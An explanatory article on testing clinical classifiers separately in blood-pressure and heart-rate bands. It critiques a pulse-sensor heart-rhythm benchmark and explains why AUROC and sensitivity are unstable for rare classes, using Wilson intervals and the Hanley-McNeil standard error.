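# Testing clinical machine-learning models by physiological state, and why results for rare classes are unstable

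## Testing a clinical classifier separately in each physiological state

A clinical classifier is a computer program that uses a patient's data to estimate whether the patient has a condition or will soon develop it. Some classifiers analyze a single X-ray or blood sample, while others continuously monitor a hospital patient's vital signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) cites an estimate that 65% of US hospitals used tools built on prediction models in 2023.

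Developers test a classifier on records whose correct answers are known, and usually report one performance figure for the whole test set. Some also report a figure for each physiological state the patient was in during the recording, such as low blood pressure or a fast heart rate. When the classifier is detecting a common condition, these figures often agree. For rare conditions, they can range from near-perfect to worse than guessing, as Moulaeifard, Aston and colleagues (2026) found in *Deriving Health Metrics from the Photoplethysmogram* with software that identifies heart rhythms from a pulse sensor.

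### From a score to an alarm

A classifier outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1, that should be higher for patients who have the condition. *FAMEWS* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2024) describes an early-warning system for intensive care that takes in a patient's laboratory values, medications and vital signs as time series. At every time step, the system computes a score for the risk of an event such as circulatory failure within the next 12 hours. It raises an alarm only when the score is above a decision threshold.

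Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more true cases but produces more false alarms. Moulaeifard and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier leaves at least 80% of the recordings without a given rhythm unflagged, then report the share of recordings with that rhythm that it detects. They also do the reverse, fixing the share of recordings with the rhythm that the classifier detects and reporting the share without it that are left unflagged.

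### The measures, on one table of counts

Suppose a hospital tests a classifier on 1,000 patients, 20 with the condition (positive cases) and 980 without it (negative cases).

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the classifier detects, here 16 of 20, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of negative cases that it does not flag, here 882 of 980, or 0.90. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are positive, 2% in this table. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, here 16 of 114, or 14%. About six in seven alarms are therefore false, even though sensitivity and specificity are both fairly high.

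That last figure depends heavily on prevalence. Writing Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and p for prevalence,

positive predictive value = (Se × p) / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)).

At a prevalence of 20%, the same classifier would raise 160 correct alarms and 80 false ones among 1,000 patients, and its positive predictive value would increase from 14% to 67%. Comparing positive predictive values between two groups of patients therefore also means comparing how common the condition is in each.

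The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly drawn positive case scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting half. It needs no threshold. Suppose three positive cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four negative cases score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The positive case scores higher in nine of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the negative cases tend to score higher.

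Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can miss faults that matter on a ward. Adding 0.2 to every score in one group of patients raises the number of alarms but doesn't change the AUROC within that group. A calibration test would detect the shift. In a well-calibrated model, about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% go on to have the event. Neher and Wolfson measure calibration in a subgroup as the average of outcome minus predicted risk, so a positive value means the model underestimates risk in that subgroup.

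Many papers on rare conditions also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision (positive predictive value) against recall (sensitivity). This area depends on prevalence because precision does. Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits None*, tested a model that predicts death in intensive care and found a precision-recall area of 0.61 over all patients and 0.45 for Black patients. The AUROC fell much less, from 0.89 to 0.86. Some of the larger drop comes from the lower death rate among Black patients, which was 9% against 13% overall. Some may also reflect worse performance, since a significance test found that the model performed better for White than for Black patients.

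All of these measures also depend on whether events or time steps are counted. Hoche and colleagues point out that one alarm is enough to catch an event, so they count detected events as well as detected time steps. If a system raises an alarm during one hour in ten before each circulatory failure, it detects all the events but only a tenth of the time steps.

### Bands and where their limits come from

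To test by physiological state, researchers divide the test data into ranges of a vital sign and compute the same measures within each. One such range is a band, or in statistical language a stratum. The AUROC on all the test data together is the pooled AUROC. Moulaeifard and colleagues use these bands:

| Vital sign | Band | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats a minute) | Slow (bradycardia) | below 60 |
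| | Normal | 60–100 |
| | Fast (tachycardia) | above 100 |
| Blood pressure (mmHg, systolic and diastolic) | Low (hypotension) | below 90, or below 60 |
| | Normal | 90–119 and 60–79 |
| | Elevated | 120–129 and below 80 |
| | Stage 1 hypertension | 130–139, or 80–89 |
| | Stage 2 hypertension | 140 or more, or 90 or more |

The limits come from clinical guidelines. Those for heart rate go back to the American Heart Association's 2005 guidelines for resuscitation and emergency care, and those for raised blood pressure to a 2017 American guideline on preventing and managing hypertension. Clinicians already use these limits, and developers can't change them after seeing the results. But the limits weren't designed for testing software, so nothing ensures that each band contains enough positive cases to measure performance. They also put a heart rate of 101 in the same band as 160 but in a different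 band from 99. A blood pressure of 150/55 meets the conditions for both low pressure and stage 2 hypertension, so an extra rule is needed to assign it to the higher category.

Neher and Wolfson instead used an algorithm that sets the limits from the data. It tests each patient characteristic for a mismatch between predicted risk and observed outcome, splits the patients at the value where the mismatch is largest, and repeats the search inside each part, up to five levels deep. They ran it on six models that predict death after a heart attack. Performance consistently differed by blood pressure, Killip class (a bedside grade of heart failure), age and sex. A search like this can find unsuspected groups in which a model performs poorly, but it can also end in very small groups whose results do not hold up in new data. Neher and Wolfson therefore recommend checking which findings remain as the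 smallest groups are removed.

### Why an average is not enough

If 15 of the 20 positive cases in the earlier example had normal blood pressure and 5 had low blood pressure, the classifier might have detected 14 of the 15 and 2 of the 5. Overall sensitivity would still be 0.80, but it would be 0.93 for patients with normal blood pressure and 0.40 for those with low blood pressure. Patients with low blood pressure may already be in shock, so the classifier would miss more cases in the group for whom a late alarm is most dangerous.

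The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made the same argument in its January 2025 draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. The agency asks manufacturers to report results by subgroup, because good performance in some groups can mask poor performance in others and could make the device unsafe for patients in those other groups. Its examples of subgroups include sex, age, ethnicity, study site and disease severity. They don't include vital signs, and severity is the closest. The guidance is not yet final, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that finishing it is one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

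Roller and colleagues cite Article 13 of the EU AI Act, which requires the instructions for a high-risk system to give, when appropriate, its performance for specific persons or groups. They want medical models to come with something like the leaflet in a box of pills, listing results by subgroup so that doctors know when to distrust a prediction.

### How state differs from sex or ethnicity

Much of the method for subgroup testing grew out of work on fairness between demographic groups, but testing by heart rate differs from testing by sex in several ways besides the labels.

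A patient's physiological state changes over time. A test by sex puts all of a woman's recordings in the same group, but her heart rate may be 55 at night and 110 during a fever, which puts her in two heart-rate bands. A comparison of bands is then partly a comparison of patients with themselves. Hoche and colleagues urge auditors to look beyond demographics, but they form their groups from facts that stay fixed for a whole hospital stay, such as the reason for admission. Manufacturers can often check whether a device gives consistent results by measuring the same patient twice, but the FDA notes that this fails for a monitor that tracks changing physiology in real time, because the same true value can't be measured again.

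A patient's physiological state can alter the signal. A pulse sensor shines light into the skin and records changes in blood volume. Moulaeifard and colleagues note that the tone and stiffness of the arteries vary with blood pressure and change the shape and timing of the pulse wave. Heart rate also determines how many beats a recording contains. Their model classifies 30-second segments, which hold 25 beats at a heart rate of 50 beats per minute and 60 beats at 120. Software that looks for irregular gaps between beats can therefore use less than half as many gaps in the slower recording.

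The model may also use the physiological state as an input. Early-warning systems take in vital signs directly, and other classifiers may be able to infer them from the signal. In the pulse-sensor benchmark, one network trained to estimate heart rate was off by an average of 1.13 beats per minute. A rhythm classifier can therefore use a fast pulse as a clue to the rhythm, but that clue is much less useful within a single heart-rate band, where all the pulse rates are similar.

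Some diagnoses are defined partly by the physiological state used to split the data. Sinus rhythm is the heart's normal rhythm, and sinus tachycardia is the same rhythm at more than 100 beats a minute. Because heart rate separates the two, splitting recordings by heart rate also partly sorts them by diagnosis. In the results of Moulaeifard and colleagues, the AUROC for detecting sinus rhythm was 0.93 in women and 0.92 in men, close to the pooled value of 0.93. It was lower in every heart-rate band, at 0.72 in the slow band, 0.86 in the normal band and 0.76 in the fast band. They also report an AUROC of 0.72 for sinus tachycardia in the band below 60 beats a minute. No such case can exist by definition, so the positive cases there must have a wrong rhythm label, a wrong heart rate, or a label and rate taken at different moments. Blood pressure raises the same problem in early-warning systems,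 since Hoche and colleagues note that clinicians can define circulatory failure by blood pressure and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.

Finally, an abnormal vital sign prompts treatment. If doctors act on a high predicted risk and the treatment works, fewer patients have the event, and a sound model appears to overestimate risk. Neher and Wolfson correct for this by estimating what would have happened without treatment. The bias could be large in a low-blood-pressure band, where staff tend to treat patients quickly.

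### Four explanations for a poor band

A low or erratic result in one band can have four explanations. First, the band may hold few positive cases. If there are only five, each from a different patient, one patient's result changes the sensitivity by 0.20, and even large gaps may be noise. Roller and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.97 for Hispanic patients and 0.89 for White patients, but their test found no significant difference. Second, the positive cases may come from few patients, even if there are hundreds of recordings. Third, the band may contain different kinds of positive and negative cases, or the same kinds in different proportions. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible predictor will generally perform differently across groups whose data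 differ, so a gap alone does not prove a fault in the model. Fourth, the model may really be worse in that state, perhaps because its training data included few such patients or because the signal carries less information there. Several of these explanations can apply to the same band, and fixing one problem may not fix another. For example, recording the same five patients for longer adds positive cases but no new patients.

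## One test in detail: heart rhythms read from a pulse sensor

All four explanations probably apply to the benchmark by Moulaeifard and colleagues. They trained neural networks to recognize 13 heart rhythms, some common and some very rare, from a pulse sensor alone, and reported the results in five blood-pressure bands and three heart-rate bands. The results barely change between pressure bands for the common rhythms, but for the rarest they change so much that it is hard to say how well the networks detect them.

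### What the sensor measures

The pulse sensor uses a technique called photoplethysmography. It shines red, green or infrared light into the tissue and measures how much passes through or reflects back. That amount changes with every heartbeat, so the signal is a series of waves, one for each beat. Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*, explain that the shape of each wave carries information about blood flow, while the time between waves relates to heart rhythm. Hospital finger clips that measure blood oxygen use the same technique, as do smartwatches.

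Doctors normally diagnose a heart rhythm from an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. A pulse sensor measures only the pulse at the fingertip, which is enough to detect some rhythms. In atrial fibrillation, the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of contracting, and the gaps between pulses become irregular. Ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes fatal rhythm that starts in the lower chambers, is harder to detect because its pulse can be as regular as that of a harmless fast rhythm. Supraventricular tachycardia is also fast but starts above the lower chambers. In sinus arrhythmia, which is usually harmless, the heart beats normally except that the gaps between beats lengthen and shorten, often with breathing.

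### The recordings and their labels

The recordings come from a dataset that Moulaeifard, Charlton and Strodthoff describe in *MIMIC-III-Ext-PPG* (2026). They extracted it from MIMIC-III, an archive of intensive-care records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It contains 6,399,754 segments of 30 seconds each, or about 53,000 hours of signal, from 6,189 patients with an average age of 64.

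The segment labels come from hospital staff's notes of patients' rhythms in the medical record. The researchers applied each note to the signal just before it, going back to the previous note or 15 minutes, whichever was shorter, so one note can label up to 30 segments. If the rhythm changed during that time, some of the labels are wrong. This is most likely for rhythms that come in short bursts, as ventricular tachycardia often does. Harris and colleagues mention a check of the labels against manual annotations, but only for atrial fibrillation.

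The researchers took each segment's heart rate and blood pressure from other sensors. They computed heart rate from an ECG recorded at the same time, which was available for 5,924 patients. Blood pressure came from a continuous recording inside an artery, available for only 2,391 patients, or 39%. Doctors usually place an arterial catheter in patients whose pressure needs close watching, so these patients probably differ from the rest.

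Sinus rhythm makes up 62% of all segments, and ventricular tachycardia one in 5,000. The 1,273 ventricular tachycardia segments come from 53 patients and total less than 11 hours of signal.

Those 53 patients contributed unequal numbers of segments. In the first release of the dataset, six weeks earlier, Moulaeifard, Charlton and Strodthoff (2026) listed only 16 patients with ventricular tachycardia, who supplied 1,146 segments. They had discarded about 30% of all segments as possibly mislabelled, but then traced the problem to corrupted downloads and restored 1.5 million segments. This added 37 patients with ventricular tachycardia but only 127 ventricular tachycardia segments. Unless many labels changed between releases, the original 16 patients still supply about nine-tenths of the ventricular tachycardia segments.

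### Three tasks, two networks and ten folds

Moulaeifard and colleagues set three classification tasks. In the simplest, a network gives one score for atrial fibrillation and another for atrial flutter, a related rhythm in which the upper chambers beat very fast but regularly. In the second, one score covers all the sinus rhythms (normal, fast, slow and irregular) and the other covers atrial fibrillation and flutter. The third task has a separate score for each of the 13 rhythms with more than 1,000 segments. Rarer rhythms stay in the data as negative cases. The researchers left out about 150,000 segments with heart block or bundle branch block, which are faults in the heart's electrical conduction, because these can accompany other rhythms.

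The AUROC for ventricular tachycardia therefore measures how well a network ranks segments with that rhythm above all other segments, most of which are sinus rhythm.

The researchers divided the patients, rather than the segments, into ten groups, or folds, each with a similar mix of rhythms, ages and cardiovascular diagnoses. They trained the networks on seven folds, used the eighth to choose the best version of each network, and tested on the last two. No patient appeared in both training and testing, so a network couldn't score well by matching test segments to patients in its training data.

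Holding out two of the ten folds leaves about a fifth of the patients for testing. The test group has more than 1,000 patients with sinus rhythm and about 226 with atrial fibrillation, but only about 11 with ventricular tachycardia. If those 11 were as likely as other patients to have pressure recordings, about four of them supplied all the ventricular tachycardia results in the five pressure bands.

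The two networks were XResNet1d101, which is deep and has many parameters, and LeNet1D, a small baseline. They performed almost equally on common rhythms, with an AUROC of 0.93 each for sinus rhythm and 0.96 against 0.94 for atrial fibrillation. On rare rhythms, their scores sometimes differed widely. For ventricular tachycardia, the deep network scored 0.75 and the small one 0.63. For junctional rhythm, which starts between the upper and lower chambers, the small network scored higher, at 0.83 against 0.62. Only 78 patients had this rhythm.

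Moulaeifard and colleagues also tested the deep network on recordings that another group had collected. Its AUROC for atrial fibrillation in the simplest task was 0.97, about the same as before. In the 13-rhythm task, AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.83 for sinus rhythm and from 0.78 to 0.65 for supraventricular tachycardia, but rose from 0.75 to 0.79 for ventricular tachycardia. The researchers suggest that the score for sinus rhythm fell because the network distinguishes four kinds of it, while the outside dataset has only one category.

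### A reading that fits two bands

The researchers then split the deep network's test results by the limits listed earlier. The pressure limits overlap for readings such as 150/55, and also for 125/55. A reading of 125/55 counts as low because the diastolic pressure is below 60, and as elevated because the systolic pressure is between 120 and 129 and the diastolic is below 80. The rule that puts 150/55 in the higher category covers only the stages of hypertension, which don't include elevated pressure. Moulaeifard and colleagues don't say where they put 125/55.

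The low-pressure band also includes patients whose systolic pressure is not low. A reading of 115/55, which is not unusual in older people with stiff arteries, falls in this band because of its diastolic pressure. Good results in the band are therefore not evidence that the network works in patients who are in shock.

*Benchmark Problems and Benchmark Datasets* (Hackstein, Alastruey and colleagues, 2026) shares all four of the heart-rhythm benchmark's authors but uses different blood-pressure limits. It follows a 2024 European guideline with three classes and no low band. Under that scheme, a pressure of 125/55 is elevated, and so is 115/75, which counts as normal in the heart-rhythm benchmark. In one of the report's datasets, each person also has a single baseline pressure, so the class describes the person rather than a temporary state. Results from the two schemes can't be compared band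 by band, even where the bands share a name.

### Results by band

The table gives the deep network's AUROC for five of the rhythms. The figures for atrial fibrillation come from the simplest task and the others from the 13-rhythm task. Patient and segment counts are totals for the whole dataset, including the training folds. A dash marks a band that Moulaeifard and colleagues left empty for lack of samples.

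| | Atrial fibrillation | Sinus rhythm | Sinus arrhythmia | Supraventricular tachycardia | Ventricular tachycardia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,132 | 5,316 | 105 | 193 | 53 |
| Segments | 597,769 | 3,950,724 | 7,224 | 6,342 | 1,273 |
| **All test data** | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Low pressure | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Normal pressure | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
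| Elevated pressure | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.86 | – | – |
| Stage 1 hypertension | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 | – |
| Stage 2 hypertension | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Heart rate below 60 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Heart rate 60–100 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Heart rate above 100 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Ventricular tachycardia has an AUROC of 0.92 at low blood pressure, 0.92 at normal pressure and 0.42 in stage 2 hypertension. If these figures are accurate, the network detects this rhythm very well in most patients but does worse than guessing in those with high pressure. The AUROC for supraventricular tachycardia falls from 0.93 to 0.62 to 0.47 and then rises to 0.86 as pressure increases. It would be strange for blood pressure to have this effect. Sinus rhythm stays between 0.92 and 0.96 across the same bands. The ventricular tachycardia figures come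 from perhaps four patients, so one unusual patient could account for the drop.

Both tachycardias also have results in the band below 60 beats a minute. These rhythms are fast by definition, so the positive cases there must be the same kind of error as the sinus tachycardia cases described earlier.

Sinus rhythm scores lower within every heart-rate band than it does overall, as described earlier. So do the other rhythms that doctors define by heart rate. Sinus tachycardia falls from 0.97 overall to between 0.72 and 0.90, and sinus bradycardia (the same normal rhythm at a slow rate) falls from 0.96 to between 0.58 and 0.90. Small samples are an unlikely cause, because these rhythms are among the most common in the data. It is more likely that splitting by heart rate removes a clue the network relies on.

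For sinus arrhythmia, the gap is in the opposite direction. The network's AUROC is 0.61 on all the test data, not much better than guessing, but between 0.73 and 0.93 in each of the eight bands. The pooled AUROC can be lower than all eight because it is not an average of them and also compares positive cases in one band with negative cases in another.

The AUROC for atrial fibrillation rises most consistently with heart rate, from 0.88 in the slow band to 0.96 in the middle band and 0.97 in the fast band. For atrial flutter, it rises from 0.74 in the slow band to 0.86 in the fast band. The network may really be worse at low heart rates, since a slow recording contains fewer gaps between beats, but the mix of other rhythms also changes between bands and could contribute to the trend.

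### Sensitivity and specificity within bands

For each band, Moulaeifard and colleagues also report sensitivity at a specificity of at least 0.80, and specificity at a sensitivity of at least 0.80.

| Rhythm and band | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation, heart rate below 60 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Atrial fibrillation, heart rate above 100 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
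| Sinus rhythm, heart rate below 60 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Ventricular tachycardia, normal pressure | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Ventricular tachycardia, stage 2 hypertension | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Supraventricular tachycardia, heart rate above 100 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The network misses 21% of atrial fibrillation segments in the slow band and 4% in the fast band. In stage 2 hypertension, it detects 15% of ventricular tachycardia segments, whereas random scores would detect about 20% at the same specificity.

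The last row can't be right, because a classifier with that sensitivity and specificity would have an AUROC of at least 0.90, not 0.73. Atrial pacing, a rhythm driven by a pacemaker, has the same sensitivity and specificity in the same band but an AUROC of 0.96, so the last row looks like it contains a copying error.

The researchers don't say whether they chose one threshold for all the test data or a new one in each band. The figures suggest the latter. If both thresholds in a pair come from the same group of recordings, the two figures must fall on the same side of 0.80, because the network either can reach 80% on both measures at once or can't. Allowing for rounding, this holds for every pair they report by pressure and heart rate. Nothing would force this pattern if the thresholds were chosen on all the test data.

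A bedside monitor usually applies the same threshold whatever the patient's pressure. If scores run higher in one pressure band than in another, a fixed threshold would raise many false alarms in the first band and miss cases in the second. Thresholds set separately for each band hide this problem, so a hospital can't use these figures to estimate how many alarms to expect in each state.

### The researchers' own reading

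Moulaeifard and colleagues conclude that blood pressure has little influence on the detection of the main rhythms, and their figures support this. They attribute the larger swings in results for rarer rhythms to having fewer samples and to blood pressure altering the pulse wave. They also conclude that slow heart rates may make the timing patterns of different rhythms harder to tell apart. They kept the smallest classes in the benchmark to encourage work on rhythms that are clinically important and difficult to detect.

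The abstract attributes the differences between groups to "waveform differences rather than systematic bias in model behavior", but none of the reported analyses tests this claim. Testing it would require at least an estimate of how much the figures would vary by chance, and then a comparison of similar patients in different bands.

The paper lists algorithms that adapt to blood pressure first among its future work. Its results support this only weakly, since results for the common rhythms hardly change with pressure and those for the rarest change in no consistent direction. Such an algorithm would also need a separate pressure gauge, because in the same benchmark the deep network's estimates of systolic pressure from the pulse sensor were off by 16 mmHg on average, more than the width of the elevated band. Adapting to heart rate looks more promising, because results for atrial fibrillation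 show a steady trend with heart rate and the sensor measures heart rate to within about one beat a minute.

### Missing from the tables

None of the AUROCs has a confidence interval. The researchers count patients and segments for each rhythm in the whole dataset, but not in the test folds or in each band, and they don't say how few samples they considered too few. A reader can't tell whether the 0.42 for ventricular tachycardia comes from one patient or five. They also don't report calibration by band or rhythm, which could matter for rare rhythms. Harris and colleagues report that methods for estimating uncertainty in pulse-sensor classifiers tended to be reliable overall but poor for individual classes, with a bias towards the dominant one.

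The "all test data" row also covers different patients from the pressure rows beneath it, because it includes everyone in the test folds, while the pressure bands include only those with an arterial recording. The AUROC for atrial fibrillation is between 0.97 and 0.99 in four of the five pressure bands and 0.95 in the other, against 0.96 overall. The network may do better on patients with arterial catheters, or their recordings may contain an easier mix of rhythms. An overall AUROC for patients with pressure recordings would be a fair baseline for the pressure bands, but Moulaeifard and colleagues don't report one.

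Other researchers could fill in much of this. The file that accompanies the dataset lists the patient, rhythm, heart rate, blood pressure and fold for every segment. Anyone with access to it could count the patients with each rhythm in each band without running a network.

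## Why few positive cases make the measures swing

Moulaeifard and colleagues report their AUROCs for rare rhythms without confidence intervals, so a reader has to estimate how far chance alone could move them. The effect of chance depends mostly on how many positive cases a band contains, and a few short formulas approximate it well. The formulas assume that each case comes from a different patient, so they understate the uncertainty when many recordings come from a few patients.

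### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

Suppose a classifier would have a sensitivity of 0.80 if developers could test it on every patient with the condition. In practice they test it on a sample. If the sample contains five positive cases, these are the possible results:

| Cases detected | Measured sensitivity | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 33% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 41% |
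| 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 20% |
| 2 or fewer | 0.40 or lower | 6% |

The same classifier looks perfect in a third of such tests and has a measured sensitivity of 0.60 or lower in a quarter of them.

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate from one sample and the true value. For a proportion with true value p, measured on n cases,

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n).

At a sensitivity of 0.80, the standard error is 0.18 with 5 positive cases, 0.13 with 10 and 0.04 with 100. It shrinks with the square root of the number of positive cases, so halving it takes four times as many.

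A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from a sample by a method that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The method's coverage is the percentage of samples in which it actually does. Statisticians measure coverage by choosing a true value, simulating thousands of samples, calculating an interval from each and counting how many intervals contain the true value. Coverage describes the method, because any single interval either contains the true value or doesn't.

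André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, describe two ways a method for computing 95% confidence intervals can go wrong. If its coverage is below 95%, the intervals are too narrow or off-center, and readers will trust the result too much. If its coverage is above 95%, the intervals are usually wider than necessary. The researchers rank coverage above width because a narrow interval that often misses the true value is misleading.

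### Sensitivity needs positive cases, specificity needs negative ones

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the standard error is 0.09 for sensitivity, which is calculated from 20 positive cases, and 0.01 for specificity, which is calculated from 980 negative ones. If the hospital tested another 100,000 patients without the condition, it would know the specificity almost exactly, but the sensitivity would be as uncertain as before.

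With few positive cases, sensitivity also moves in jumps, such as the steps of 0.20 in the table for five cases. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, argue that such jumps can exaggerate or hide differences between groups of unequal size. They also counted the possible results tables for which a measure is undefined. Ten patients can fall into a table's four cells (detected, missed, falsely flagged and correctly unflagged) in 286 ways, and sensitivity is undefined in the 11 that contain no positive cases.

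The jumps matter when developers use the test data to set a threshold. With five unrelated positive cases, a model must detect four to reach the benchmark's target sensitivity of at least 0.80, so the threshold has to be just below the second-lowest of the five scores. The reported specificity then depends on one patient's score, even if the band contains a million negative cases. If developers fix the threshold beforehand, specificity depends only on the negative cases.

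### The Wilson interval

The simplest 95% interval for a proportion, the Wald interval, is the measured proportion plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 8 detected out of 10, it runs from 0.55 to 1.05, although a proportion can't exceed 1. For 10 out of 10, it runs from 1.00 to 1.00, because the formula calculates the standard error from the measured proportion instead of the true one, which gives zero when the measured proportion is 1.

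Wilson's method, which dates from 1927, avoids this problem by considering each possible true value in turn. It keeps those for which the observed result would be within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from the possible true value instead of the measured one. Writing m for the measured proportion, n for the number of cases and z for 1.96, the interval is

(m + z²/2n ± z × √(m(1 − m)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

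For 8 out of 10, this gives an interval of 0.49 to 0.94. If the true sensitivity were 0.49, the standard error with 10 cases would be 0.158, and 1.96 times that is 0.31. The observed 0.80 is 0.31 above 0.49, so 0.49 is the lower end of the interval.

When the classifier detects all n cases, the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + 3.84). For 10 out of 10, the interval is 0.72 to 1.00. The lower limit drops to 0.57 for 5 out of 5 and 0.44 for 3 out of 3, and rises to 0.93 for 50 out of 50.

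The choice of method makes a large difference when sensitivity is high, as developers hope it will be. If the true sensitivity is 0.90 and there are 10 positive cases, the Wald interval contains 0.90 in only 65% of samples, mostly because it misses 0.90 whenever the classifier detects all 10. The Wilson interval contains it in 93%. *Confidence Intervals Based on the Modified Chi-Squared Distribution* (2025) also reports that the Wilson interval compares well with the Wald interval, as does the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds about two detected and two missed cases to the data before applying the Wald formula. A newer method did better than all three for proportions below 0.1 or above 0.9, but was otherwise similar to the Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals.

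For the 1,000 patients, the Wilson interval is 0.58 to 0.92 for sensitivity and 0.88 to 0.92 for specificity.

### The standard error of AUROC

Like sensitivity, AUROC can swing when there are few positive cases, even though it compares every positive case with every negative one. Five positive and 1,000 negative cases make 5,000 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent. If one positive case has an unusually low score, nearly all of its 1,000 comparisons will be wrong.

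AUROC is also the average, across positive cases, of the share of negative cases that score lower. In the earlier example, the positive cases scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the negative cases 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The shares are 1, 0.75 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 0.75. If the third positive case had scored 0.05, its share would be 0 and the AUROC 0.58. When there are many negative cases, the AUROC of a band with five positive cases is in effect an average of five numbers.

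Hanley and McNeil (1982) published a formula for the resulting uncertainty in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. With A for the AUROC, P for the number of positive cases and N for the number of negative cases, the variance (the square of the standard error) is

[A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (P × N).

Q₁ is the chance that two randomly drawn positive cases both outscore one negative case, and is approximately A/(2 − A). Q₂ is the chance that one positive case outscores two negative cases, and is approximately 2A²/(1 + A). Both formulas are exact if the scores in each class follow an exponential distribution, and are reasonable approximations for many other distributions.

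If N is very large, the first two terms become negligible after division by P × N, and the variance is close to (Q₂ − A²)/P. Putting in the approximation for Q₂ gives

standard error = √(A²(1 − A) / ((1 + A) × P)).

The simplified formula no longer includes N, the number of negative cases. With 10 positive cases and an AUROC of 0.80, the full formula gives a standard error of 0.102 for 10 negative cases, 0.086 for 100 and 0.084 for a million, so adding negative cases beyond the first hundred or so barely reduces it.

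*Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (Pollet and McDermott, 2026) compares 12 algorithms for predicting events from hospital records. It uses a quicker rule to exclude tasks with too few cases to measure AUROC well: the standard error is at most about 1/(2√n), where n is the size of the smaller class. The rule treats the AUROC, A, as a proportion measured on n cases, so its variance is A(1 − A)/n, which can't exceed 1/(4n).

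| Positive cases | Sensitivity of 0.80 | AUROC of 0.80, simple formula | 1/(2√n) rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

At an AUROC of 0.80, the rule gives almost twice the standard error of the simple formula because it allows for the worst case, an AUROC of 0.5 in which each positive case outscores either all the negative cases or none. Pollet and McDermott required at least 150 cases in the smaller class for randomly generated prediction tasks, which limits the standard error to 0.041, and at least 40 for tasks that clinicians would care about, which limits it to 0.079. They present the rule as a way to choose tasks, not as a source of confidence intervals. It's also useful for planning a test, before the score distribution is known.

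AUROC is more stable than sensitivity for the same number of positive cases, but it is still imprecise in a small band. When the true value is 0.80, a 95% confidence interval of ±0.05 requires about 110 positive cases for AUROC and 250 for sensitivity. If one patient in 1,000 has the condition, a hospital would need to test about 110,000 patients to measure AUROC that precisely.

The same arithmetic applies to results that look worse than guessing. According to GraphPad, its statistics program Prism tests whether a classifier differs from guessing by using the standard error at an AUROC of 0.5. With plentiful negative cases, that is 0.29/√P. The benchmark reports an AUROC of 0.42 for ventricular tachycardia in stage 2 hypertension. For that to be significantly below 0.5, the test would need about 50 unrelated positive patients, and the whole test group probably has about 11.

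### The number of events matters more than their rate

A dataset often contains few cases of a rare condition, but a large enough one can contain thousands. In *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025) used a simulation to test whether AUROC becomes unreliable because events make up a small share of the data or because there are few of them in total.

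The study started with 3,081,420 outpatient mental health visits, one per patient. Self-inflicted injury or poisoning followed 0.92% of the visits within 90 days. The researchers kept the patients' real data on 149 variables but generated the outcomes with a statistical model, so that they could set the event rate at 0.46%, 0.92% or 1.84%. At each rate they drew datasets of 5,000 to 1 million visits and trained three kinds of model. They estimated performance by cross-validation, which trains a model on nine-tenths of the data, tests it on the rest, and repeats this until every tenth has served as the test set. They then compared the estimates with the models' performance on 1.6 million new cases. They repeated each combination 2,500 times.

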